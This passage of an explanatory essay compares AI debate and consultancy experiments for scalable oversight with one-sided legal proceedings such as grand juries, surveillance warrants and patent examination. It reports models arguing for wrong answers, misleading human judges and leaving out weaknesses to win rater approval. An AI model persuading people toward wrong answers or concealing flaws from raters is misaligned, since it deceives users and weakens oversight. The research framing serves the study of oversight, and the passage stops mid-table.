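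The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the students as the speaker. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference. GPT-4 debated poorly, quoting less than half as much new text as the students and often repeating itself. It was also a poor liar, and an opponent adds little when judges can already tell that the speaker is defending a wrong answer. Judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong one, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

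### Models in place of students

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues did find an advantage for debate between models. They used the same kind of stories and a stronger persuader, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. A second model then chose the version most likely to persuade. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

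| Experimental judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who could ask the debaters questions did no better than people who only read the finished debate. This mildly supports the comparison with juries, since jurors mostly listen without asking questions.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the speakers were, by changing the model or the number of drafts it could choose from. The experimental judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive but less accurate when consultants were, because the extra skill helped consultants more when they defended wrong answers than right ones. This suggests that the harm from having only one persuader grows as the persuader improves.

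However, both studies hid the story from the listener and supplied quotations the listener could trust. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story and the listener could not detect it. A rater who reads a model's proof or program, by contrast, has the whole output in front of her, and her difficulty is understanding it.

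Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two situations across nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the persuaders could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge could see everything the persuaders could. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the same model or a weaker one judged.

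Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. But when Kenton and colleagues compared debate with letting the experimental judge answer alone, the benefit depended on whether information was hidden from the judge. When an article was hidden, debate usually helped, though giving the experimental judge the article helped more. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than alone, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest experimental judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

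On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the opponent mostly undid harm the first persuader had caused. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers trained the judge models to answer questions but not to judge debates, and that some extra training would improve the results.

### Listeners who already have an opinion

Raters and jurors often start with a view of the answer, unlike people judging a debate about an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested 68 people on claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each gave a verdict on a claim before and after three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing a side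 chosen at random. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Participants with mainstream views accounted for most of the gap between the formats. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% in debates and fell from 63.4% to about 56% in consultancies. They abandoned a correct first answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Sceptical participants improved with both formats, and the difference between formats was not statistically significant for them.

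The results also allow a calculation of approval rates, if approval means ending up on the consultant's side.

| | Before hearing the consultant | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a consultant who was right | 62% | 84% |
| Agreed with a consultant who was wrong | 39% | 63% |
| Likelihood ratio of approval | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The consultant won people over at almost the same rate whether it was right or wrong. Participants' approval was therefore weaker evidence that the consultant was right after the conversation than before it. Their rejections became more informative, because anyone who still disagreed after three rounds of argument was more likely to have a good reason, so overall accuracy stayed about the same. For RLHF, the drop in the reliability of approval matters more than overall accuracy, because training rewards a model for approval.

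Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge, telling it to take on the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. It reached 78.5% accuracy in debates when the debaters knew whom it was imitating. Without a persona it reached 69.8%, about the same as people. The imitations agreed with the people they imitated on only 66% of debate verdicts. Their higher accuracy may make them better raters, but it doesn't show how human raters behave.

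### Is consultancy a fair stand-in for RLHF?

Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. One objection is that no company trains a model to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Kenton and colleagues accept that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed a fairer baseline called open consultancy, where the persuader chooses which answer to defend.

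The objection is right about accuracy. A rater who believes everything is right 50% of the time with a consultant whose side is chosen by a coin toss, and 90% of the time with a model that is right 90% of the time. A developer who compared the 50% figure with the results of debate would exaggerate what an opponent adds to normal training. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it is 1 for the trusting rater in both cases.

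The approval rates themselves may change, though, when the persuader chooses its own side. Some likely changes would make real ratings better than the consultancy results suggest. A model that has made an honest mistake isn't trying to hide the evidence against its answer and may mention it in passing. Other changes would make real ratings worse. A rater who knows that a model is usually right may be less careful than one who knows that a consultant is wrong half the time. A mistaken model can also present the reasoning that misled it, which may sound better than a case it has to make up for an answer it would not have chosen. The questions a good model gets wrong are also probably harder than average.

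In three studies, the persuader chose which answer to argue for. In the open version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, it chose the correct answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images. Kenton and colleagues report that the experimental judge was equally convinced whether the persuader had chosen correctly or not. If that is literally true, the likelihood ratio is about 1. When a second model argued for the other answer, the experimental judge rejected many more of the persuader's wrong choices, but also more of its right ones.

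This trade-off can make debate look worse than it is. On the questions with a hidden article, open consultancy produced higher overall accuracy than open debate. But an experimental judge who always agreed with the consultant would have been right 88% of the time without contributing anything. Agreeing with the stronger model is a good policy if the developer only wants an answer, but it is useless as a source of training rewards because it rewards the model's mistakes as much as its successes.

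Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew a model was usually but not always correct. They asked 192 participants about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each participant answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 about each one and could then revise the answer. GPT-3.5's own answer was correct on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both sides.

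Participants were right 55% of the time on their own. After the conversation, those who had not seen the paired arguments were right 69% of the time, and those who had were right 73% of the time. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and neither group beat the 75% that GPT-3.5 achieved alone. People who saw both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. That fits the other studies, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. People who saw the paired arguments also gave somewhat less accurate confidence estimates.

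Across both groups, participants overruled the model in 72 of the 192 cases where it was wrong, so they approved about 63% of its wrong answers. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they approved about 82% of its correct ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.3, the same as for the COVID-19 consultancies, although the persuader's side in that study was random. About 80% of approved answers were correct, compared with 75% of all answers.

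In a second experiment, people did online research to check long answers by GPT-4. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, and research guidance from the same model did not help overall. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who questioned a model did better than either the people or the model alone. They found that on factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Perhaps the successful participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This works when people can answer questions that the model gets wrong, which will happen less often as models improve.

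In the third study, Elasky and colleagues let a model write a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In the consultancy version, the model argued for its solution before a weaker model. In the debate version, a critic first read the solution and decided whether to agree with it. No model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, and nothing was hidden from the experimental judge.

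The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those pairs, it lowered the false-approval rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the experimental judge rejected roughly the same share of correct solutions. The persuader's explanation had made that judge more willing to approve in general, and the critic gave the judge a specific reason to refuse, such as an input on which the program would fail.

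In the other two pairs the critic made no difference, because it was no better than the experimental judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The experimental judge also did less of its own reasoning when a critic was present. When gpt-oss-20B (a small model from OpenAI) reached a correct verdict after a consultancy, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% and otherwise tended to summarise what each side had claimed, which is the same mistake a juror makes by counting the experts on each side instead of following their reasoning.

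Most of a critic's value came from its first message. The experimental judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on programming problems, so the benefit did not come from extra computation alone. This helps developers, because one independent critique costs much less than a debate. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. They also measured only the quality of the verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful in training.

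The unfair assignment of answers to the persuader explains some of the difference in accuracy between consultancy and debate. But even when the persuader picks its own answer, approval from a judge who has heard only one side is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### Persuaders more able than any witness

Juries have only ever heard human lawyers and expert witnesses, so their record, however good, doesn't show how jurors would cope with a persuader far more capable than any human.

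The experiments with hidden stories don't fill this gap. The listeners couldn't see the story but were otherwise about as capable as the speakers, and they could understand the decisive passage once someone quoted it. A toxicologist has a similar advantage over a juror, in part, because she has read studies the juror hasn't. An AI system may also reason better than its listener, and then quoting the evidence may not be enough.

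The study by Elasky and colleagues comes closer, because it paired models of different abilities, some of them from 2026. The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and how much the critic helped. The last column uses macro-F1, scaled here from 0 to 100. This measure averages how well the experimental judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores low.

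| Task | Persuader and critic | Solved alone | Experimental judge | Solved alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
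| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The critic helped a great deal in the two pairs with the largest gaps in ability. This makes sense if a critic is only useful when it notices things the experimental judge would miss. But in these puzzles, finding the rule behind a set of coloured grids is hard, while checking a proposed rule against the examples is fairly easy, so a weak experimental judge can confirm a strong critic's objection. Where checking is as hard as solving, a larger gap may do more harm than good. The two logic pairs also used different models from the programming pairs, so the table can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the task.

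Other research suggests that oversight eventually fails as the gap in strength between the two systems grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Elasky and colleagues summarise, Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how often a weaker system successfully oversees a stronger one in four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code and a war game. They expressed the gap in Elo points, the unit used to rank chess players. On the standard scale, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 10 points for every 1 the opponent scores. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but success became less frequent in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

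An opponent of equal strength offsets part of the persuader's advantage, because it improves along with the persuader. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better at criticising. Which ability improves faster probably depends on the task. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters clearly raised judges' accuracy on questions about stories the judges could not read. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect across a wider range of tasks, and no clear trend on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

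These studies offer patchier direct evidence on how well AI systems persuade people. In 2023, GPT-4 was much worse at lying than New York University's student debaters. By 2025, GPT-4o moved people from a correct belief about COVID-19 to a wrong one in about half of the sessions where it tried. The tasks differ too much to show a trend, but the second result is troubling because GPT-4o used few of the tricks that people might be watching for. Rahman and colleagues had two models classify its tactics and found that the most common was citing conflicting evidence, while appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport were rare.

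These figures may also understate what a persuader could do. Most of the models had already gone through training that encourages honesty, and the experimenters only instructed them to argue for a side. Michael et al., Khan et al. and Kenton et al. all mention this as a possible reason dishonest models did badly. Training a persuader directly to win verdicts could remove this disadvantage.

### The size of the loss from having one persuader

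The accuracy lost with only one persuader is fairly well measured for reading comprehension with a hidden text. Michael and colleagues estimate that perfect judges would have scored about 92.5% on their questions, because some of the answer keys were flawed. Listeners who heard one human persuader fell 18.5 points short of that, and adding an opponent recovered 10 of those points. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an opponent also recovered 10 points for human listeners. One persuader still did much better than none there, because even a biased speaker had to reveal some of the story.

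Approval rates better indicate what a training signal would lose. In the table below, the ratios for two persuaders follow from debate accuracy. If listeners choose the correct answer 84% of the time, they approve 84% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 5.3.

| Persuader and task | Correct answers approved, one persuader | Wrong answers approved, one persuader | Likelihood ratio, one persuader | Likelihood ratio, two persuaders |
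|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, hidden story (Michael and colleagues) | about 88% | 40% | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4, hidden story (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 13% | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 84% | 63% | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The first row most closely resembles a trial, with skilled human speakers and a listener who depends on them for the facts. Adding an opponent more than doubled the ratio. In the second row, the persuader defended wrong answers so badly that an opponent was unnecessary. The apparent drop may be due to chance, since each format had fewer than 90 sessions. The third row is probably the best guide to how people respond to a fluent model on a subject they know a little about. In that row, approval after hearing one side was very weak evidence that the answer was right, and adding an opponent raised the ratio to roughly the level the students reached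 without one.

For programming and logic, where the rater can see the whole output, adding an opponent prevented 7 to 10 wrong approvals per 100 wrong answers in some pairs and almost none in the others. The judges in these experiments were all models, so the figures may not apply to people.

No one has measured the loss for research plans, experimental designs and long reports. Elasky and colleagues think a critic might help by pointing out a hidden assumption or a confounding factor, but they did not test this. Testing it would be difficult because developers usually lack ground truth for these tasks. A study could use old research proposals whose results are now available, as long as neither the persuaders nor the raters already know those results.

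## Legal decisions made after hearing one side, or two unequal sides

Courts and government offices also make many decisions after hearing only one party, in what lawyers call ex parte proceedings. These resemble ordinary AI rating more closely than jury trials do.

### Grand juries

Before a federal prosecutor in the United States can try someone for a serious crime, at least 12 members of a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens must normally agree that there is probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries* explains that the sessions are secret and that jurors typically hear only from the prosecutor and witnesses, not from the suspect or a defence lawyer. In fiscal year 2024, grand juries indicted just under 50,000 people, almost two for every hour they sat.

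Grand juries very rarely refuse to indict. *Federal Justice Statistics, 2016* (Motivans, 2020) lists 6 refusals in fiscal 2016, when grand juries indicted 55,227 people, so they refused about 1 request in 9,200. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the highest yearly count in the last decade of published figures was 23, in 2007. The official count may miss some refusals because it is based on the reasons prosecutors dropped cases, and a prosecutor can take a refused case to a second grand jury instead of dropping it. But John Jones, a federal judge for almost 20 years, told Salon (*Unprecedented*, 2026) that he could not recall a single refusal from his time on the bench.

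Prosecutors choose which cases to present, so a high approval rate does not prove that grand juries approve bad cases. In fiscal 2016, prosecutors dropped cases against 16,469 suspects for insufficient evidence, about 2,700 for every suspect a grand jury declined to indict.

Suppose prosecutors present 10,000 cases and 10 of them lack probable cause. If the grand jury refuses 9 of those 10 and approves everything else, its overall approval rate is 99.91%, and it approves 10% of the cases that lack probable cause. Now suppose that 1,000 of the cases lack probable cause and the grand jury again refuses 9 of them and approves everything else. Its overall approval rate is still 99.91%, but it approves 99% of the cases that lack probable cause. The number of refusals alone therefore can't show whether a grand jury is careful.

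Prosecutors may have presented weaker cases to grand juries in 2025 and 2026, which would help show how grand juries respond to them. In February 2026, a grand jury in Washington refused to indict six Democratic lawmakers over a video about the duty to disobey illegal orders. Just Security's *Zero Evidence* counts at least 18 publicly reported refusals under the second Trump administration. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) describes such refusals as a striking departure from the usual deference to prosecutors. The true number is probably higher, since *Case Tracker Year One Observations*, by the criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL, found that refusals are reported inconsistently. Federal courts in Washington and northern Illinois now require prosecutors to tell a judge about each refusal.

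A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *Grand Juries*, argues that indictment rates used to be high because prosecutors dropped weak cases themselves, and that grand juries refused to indict more often when political appointees bypassed this internal review. If so, grand jurors can recognise at least some weak cases after hearing only one side. But many of the refusals involved protesters or well-known opponents of the president, and jurors may already have heard the other side in the news. It is less clear how they would treat a weak case against someone they had never heard of.

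Prosecutors also have a reason to be selective about whom they indict, because a defence lawyer may expose poor evidence at trial. In fiscal 2016, federal jury trials ended in conviction for 1,395 defendants and in acquittal or a mistrial for 248, or 15% of the total. A model trained on ratings lacks this reason to be selective, because its output gets no second hearing unless the developer arranges one.

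### Surveillance warrants

Surveillance warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 rarely get a second hearing. The government applies in secret to a special court of federal judges for permission to wiretap or search suspected foreign agents, and most targets never find out. According to the Justice Department's yearly reports to Congress, the court refused 11 of the more than 33,900 applications the government made from 1979 to 2012.

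Here too the raw approval rate is misleading, because the government normally sends a draft first, then changes or withdraws the request after the court's legal staff raise questions. In a 2013 letter to the Senate, the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, wrote that 24.4% of matters over three months had changed in substance after the court's inquiries or actions. In the federal courts' statistics for 2017, judges granted 1,147 of 1,614 applications without changes, modified 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 outright, so about 29% were not granted as submitted.

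In 2015, Congress required the court to designate at least five outside advocates who can advise it. The court normally appoints one when an application raises a new or significant question of law. These advocates can argue for privacy, but they do not represent the target, and nobody rewards them for obtaining a refusal. An ordinary application that depends on disputed facts usually has no outside advocate.

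The case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, shows how hearing only one side can go wrong. The court approved four successive applications to monitor him in 2016 and 2017. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in them. For example, the FBI had left out that Page had for years been an approved contact of another American agency and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. Page could have pointed this out if he had known about the application. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two applications had lacked probable cause. The judges who approved the applications were experienced lawyers, and they went wrong because they lacked a fact that the applicant had.

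### Patent examination

Patent examination is probably the closest legal parallel to AI rating. An applicant claims that an invention is new and not obvious, and no competitor is there to disagree. The examiner must grant the patent unless she can state a reason to refuse. The United States Patent and Trademark Office receives 300,000 to 500,000 applications a year, and an examiner spends an average of only 19 hours on each, including the search for earlier inventions. Patent lawyers file many applications, so they can learn what examiners accept. But examiners have technical training in their field, which many raters lack.

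*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) examines what happens when patent examiners have less time. The patent office expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the pay grades, so each promotion cuts their time per application by roughly 10 to 15%. An examiner in GS-14, the highest grade studied, gets about half as long as one in GS-7. For applications about artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4.

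The study covers 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners between 2001 and 2012. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so the results do not simply reflect differences between lenient and strict examiners. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners were unlikely to have received better inventions.

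Examiners' grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, depending on the statistical method. The overall grant rate was 68%. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and raised fewer obviousness objections, which take especially long to prepare. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often, and later patents cited them less, which suggests that the additional patents were weaker than average. Frakes and Wasserman published a peer-reviewed version in 2017.

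The last two promotions also let examiners sign off on more of their work without a supervisor, so less supervision may explain part of the effect. In the version of the analysis that separates rank from years of experience, 5.8 points of the 10.8-point rise in grant rates came with these two promotions.

*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a later study of drug patents, addresses this problem. Its evidence includes a 2010 reform that gave every examiner two more hours per application, with no promotion involved. Indirect measures of the patents' validity improved after the reform. Across the study's estimates, 50% more time was associated with a 10-percentage-point drop in the share of invalid secondary patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes a drug. Promotions had no such effect on patents for active ingredients, where the rules are clearer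 and examiners have good tools for searching chemical structures. Lack of time therefore seems to matter most when the answer is hard to check, as it often is for raters.

### What happens when an opponent arrives later

Since 2012, competitors and others have been able to challenge a granted patent before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board through inter partes review, in which the challenger and the patent owner both present arguments to specialised judges. The outcomes show how some decisions made after hearing one side hold up when judges hear both.

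Patent claims, each of which defines part of what the patent's owner controls, are approved by an examiner but often don't hold up when the Patent Trial and Appeal Board reviews them. USPTO's *Trial Stats FY25 Q4* reports that in final decisions during fiscal 2025, the board found 5,051 claims unpatentable and 1,420 patentable, so 78% of the claims that reached a decision failed. The long-run figure is about 74%, according to Mondaq's *IPR and PGR Statistics for Final Written Decisions*. JD Supra's *Trial Statistics Trends at the PTAB* counts petitions instead, and finds that 387 of 1,470 reached a final decision in fiscal 2025. The board rejected all the claims at issue in 250 of those 387 and upheld all of them in 62.

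The three-quarters figure overstates the share of all patents that are invalid, because challengers choose patents that look weak and are worth fighting over. The fiscal 2025 figures cover only 1,234 patents, while the office grants more than 300,000 a year. This selection makes patent examiners look worse than they are, whereas the selection of cases for grand juries makes them look more accurate than their approval rate alone could justify.

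The result also depends on which challenges the board agrees to hear. It accepted about 65% of them in October 2024 and 37% in February 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). Unified Patents, which itself challenges patents, puts the rate at 54% for July and August 2026. The quality of old patents can't have changed that quickly, so the swings must mostly reflect policy and the choice of cases.

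The standard of proof is also in dispute. The board cancels a claim if it is more likely than not invalid, while courts presume a patent is valid and demand stronger evidence. A critic quoted in IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) complains that patent challenges are "rigged to ignore the presumption of validity".

A more cautious calculation counts every claim challenged in fiscal 2025, including those that never reached a decision. The board overturned at least 22% of these 22,524 approved claims. That is still a large share, but it reflects more than the effect of having an opponent. The challenger's lawyers can spend months looking for earlier inventions, so the board also benefits from a far longer search than the examiner could make.

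### A duty to disclose the other side's case

At an ordinary trial, a lawyer doesn't generally have to volunteer facts that hurt her client, because the other side is supposed to find them. When the court hears only one side, Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules requires her to tell it every material fact she knows that it needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". Most states base their own rules for lawyers on the Model Rules.

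A typical case is an emergency order that a court issues before the other party can respond. The law requires candour from the party seeking the order and limits how long the order lasts. In federal court, an order made without notice normally expires within 14 days, and the other party can ask the court to lift it sooner.

The duty is weaker in some of the proceedings that most resemble AI rating. In *United States v. Williams* (1992), the Supreme Court held that federal prosecutors have no legal duty to show a grand jury evidence in the suspect's favour. Justice Department policy requires them to disclose such evidence if it is substantial, but a violation of that policy is not enough to get an indictment dismissed. Jones, the former judge interviewed by Salon, said prosecutors typically present only the evidence they need to establish probable cause.

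Patent applicants must disclose any relevant earlier inventions they know of, but they have no duty to search for them. This gives them a reason not to search thoroughly. In Frakes and Wasserman's data, examiners rather than applicants supplied an average of 54.5% of the earlier work cited in a granted patent. Without the examiners' own searches, much of the relevant evidence might never have come up.

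A developer could easily instruct a model to follow a similar rule, for example by listing the best evidence against its answer, its least certain assumptions, and any analyses it tried and discarded. Making the model follow the rule is harder, because training on approval can favour answers that leave out their weaknesses. A lawyer, by contrast, has a reason to disclose an adverse fact even when it may lose her the case, because she risks her licence by hiding it.

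One solution is to reward the disclosure separately from the answer. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (OpenAI, 2025) tested this. After answering, a version of GPT-5 wrote a report on whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for this report depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer. The model often admitted faults that its answer had concealed, and training made the reports modestly more honest.

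This seems promising, but the developer still needs some way to tell whether the report is honest, which may be difficult on the same tasks where raters can't judge the answer. A duty to disclose known problems also doesn't cover errors the model hasn't detected, such as a false medical claim.

A developer has one advantage over a court because it can keep a complete record of a model's searches, drafts and test results and compare it with what the model disclosed. This check would easily catch a model that ran twenty analyses and reported only the most favourable one. By contrast, the inspector general took well over a year to reconstruct what the FBI had left out of the Page applications.

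### When one side is stronger

The two sides in a trial are often unequal. A company sued by a factory worker may afford better lawyers, more experts and a longer case. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge, argued in *The Search for Truth* (1975) that the adversarial system values truth too little because each lawyer's job is to win. He proposed requiring lawyers to reveal important evidence even when they did not plan to use it, which would extend something like the duty of candour to ordinary trials. In *Partisan Justice* (1980), he criticised how much the outcome depends on what each side can pay.

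Keith Findley, a law professor who co-founded the Wisconsin Innocence Project, argues in *Adversarial Inquisitions* (2011) that the two sides in criminal cases often have unequal resources. The state has police investigators and crime laboratories, while many defendants rely on overworked lawyers with little money for investigators or experts. If the defence cannot afford to test the state's evidence, it may go untested even though both sides have lawyers. The burden of proof is meant to protect defendants, but the court still won't hear from witnesses nobody looked for.

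The effect of a lawyer is hard to measure because defendants with better lawyers usually differ in other ways too. Anderson and Heaton avoided this problem in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012). In Philadelphia, one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer was assigned to the public defenders' office by an effectively random procedure. The others got private lawyers appointed by the court. The two groups of cases should therefore have been about equally strong on average.

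Compared with appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62%, and the expected time in prison by 24%. Anderson and Heaton point to differences in pay and working conditions. The appointed lawyers received low fees that gave them little reason to prepare, and they often worked alone. The public defenders had salaries and worked in teams with investigators.

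Nobody knows which of these defendants were guilty of murder, but the results imply a minimum number of errors. Suppose appointed lawyers' clients were convicted in 50 of 100 cases, and public defenders' clients in about 40 of 100 equivalent cases. If 40 convictions was the right number, the first group had at least 10 errors. If 50 was right, the second group had at least 10, and any number in between also gives a total of at least 10. "Error" is used loosely here, because many cases ended in plea deals and the line between murder and a lesser crime can be a matter of judgment. The study also measures the lawyer's effect on the whole process, not just on jurors.

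The Bradley–Terry formula from reward modelling can illustrate how unequal skill affects the value of a verdict. In this example, the right side wins 84% of the time between equals, as in the debates between New York University students. One side then gets an advantage of 1 in the formula, enough to win 73% of cases where the facts favour neither side.

| | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Likelihood ratio of a conviction |
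|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lawyers | 84% | 16% | 5.3 |
| Stronger prosecution | 93% | 34% | 2.7 |
| Stronger defence | 66% | 7% | 10 |

A stronger prosecution roughly halves the likelihood ratio, because it wins more cases that it should lose. A stronger defence makes each conviction better evidence of guilt, but lets more guilty people go. A developer who worries more about approving wrong answers than rejecting correct ones may even benefit from making the critic stronger than the model it criticises.

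### Two copies of one model

The two sides can be matched much more evenly in an AI debate than in a trial. A developer can start two copies of the same model and give them the same documents, computing budget and word limit. Unlike a court, the developer can also rerun the debate with the sides swapped, to check whether one copy won because of its answer or because it spoke last.

Even when two debaters are equally skilled, the right side may lose. Both may miss the one false step in a long argument. Copies of a model also tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. If one copy wrongly believes that a drug is safe for children, the other probably believes it too, so it can't correct the mistake. Two toxicologists who trained at different universities and read different studies are less likely to share a mistake.

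A developer could use a different company's model as the opponent instead. This would probably reduce shared mistakes but bring back the problem of unequal skill. A possible compromise is to hold two debates on the same question, one between copies of each model, and send the question to a human expert if the verdicts disagree. This would still miss any mistake that both models make.

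## Thousands of quick ratings against one long trial

Two evenly matched debaters are of little use to a rater who has no time to follow them. Developers make up for short ratings by collecting many of them, since the effort that goes into one trial could produce thousands. Collecting more ratings removes nearly all of some kinds of error but does not reduce others.

### The effort behind one decision

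Trial length varies widely between courts. The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs summarises an older study in which the median criminal trial took 6.5 hours in some courts and over 23 in others. Median civil trials took 10 to 30 hours. In England and Wales, the average Crown Court trial doubled in length between 2001 and 2024, according to an October 2025 House of Commons speech (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The speaker attributed this to courts hearing a larger share of fraud and sexual offence cases.

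*Volume and Frequency of Jury Trials in State Courts* (Hannaford-Agor and Moffett, 2024) estimates that American state courts held 125,222 jury trials in 2019, with an average of 10.2 jurors each. All but three states use 12 jurors in felony trials.

Figures on deliberation are harder to find. *Can You Predict a Verdict Based on Length of Jury Deliberations?*, a guide by the law firm Versus Texas, cites a study of 1,159 trials in one Oregon county. Juries of six deliberated for about an hour and twenty minutes on average, and juries of 12 for about two hours, which allows each of the 12 jurors about ten minutes to speak. The 26 Oregon jury trials that ended in a hung jury in 2023 lasted 1,908 minutes on average, or almost 32 hours, according to Oregon Courts' *State Trial Courts Cases Tried Analysis*.

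Jurors also get instructions, though often less help than one might expect. According to *A comment on “But have we made any progress?”* by the trial lawyer Susman (2015), jurors in American courts that year got guidance on how to deliberate in 60% of trials, got written instructions in 54%, and could ask questions in 25%.

Raters work much faster. According to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, contractors who rated Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes per response. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a computer program. They write that ratings typically come from individuals under time pressure, and that anonymous users of public comparison sites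 may spend about a minute. In the 2025 experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where people questioned GPT-3.5, the median time was about seven minutes per question. Developers publish little about how long their raters take, and experts who check proofs or write rubrics probably take far longer.

Twelve jurors at a 6.5-hour trial spend a total of 78 hours, enough for 1,560 three-minute ratings. At a 23-hour trial they spend 276 hours, enough for 5,520 ratings. These totals don't include the time of the lawyers, experts and judge.

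The number of people who do this work is not public. According to one estimate in The Nation (2025), Google may rely on up to 12,000 contract AI workers, though some of them may not rate outputs. If 12,000 people each rated 20 outputs a day, they would make 240,000 judgments daily, almost twice the number of jury trials that state courts held in all of 2019.

### When a majority beats one rater

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than one voter. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each is right with the same probability p, and their mistakes are independent, so that one voter's mistake on an item does not make another's more likely. The majority is then right with probability

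P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If p is above one half, adding voters raises P towards 1. If p is below one half, adding voters lowers P towards 0.

If three raters are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. With 11 such raters, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

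Now suppose all the raters get the same 10% of the items wrong. For example, one of these items might be a program with a bug that appears only when the input is a very large number, which no rater thinks to try. On the other 90% of items, the raters are still independent and right 70% of the time.

| Number of raters | Majority right if all mistakes are independent | Majority right if 10% of items fool everyone |
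|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 3 | 78% | 71% |
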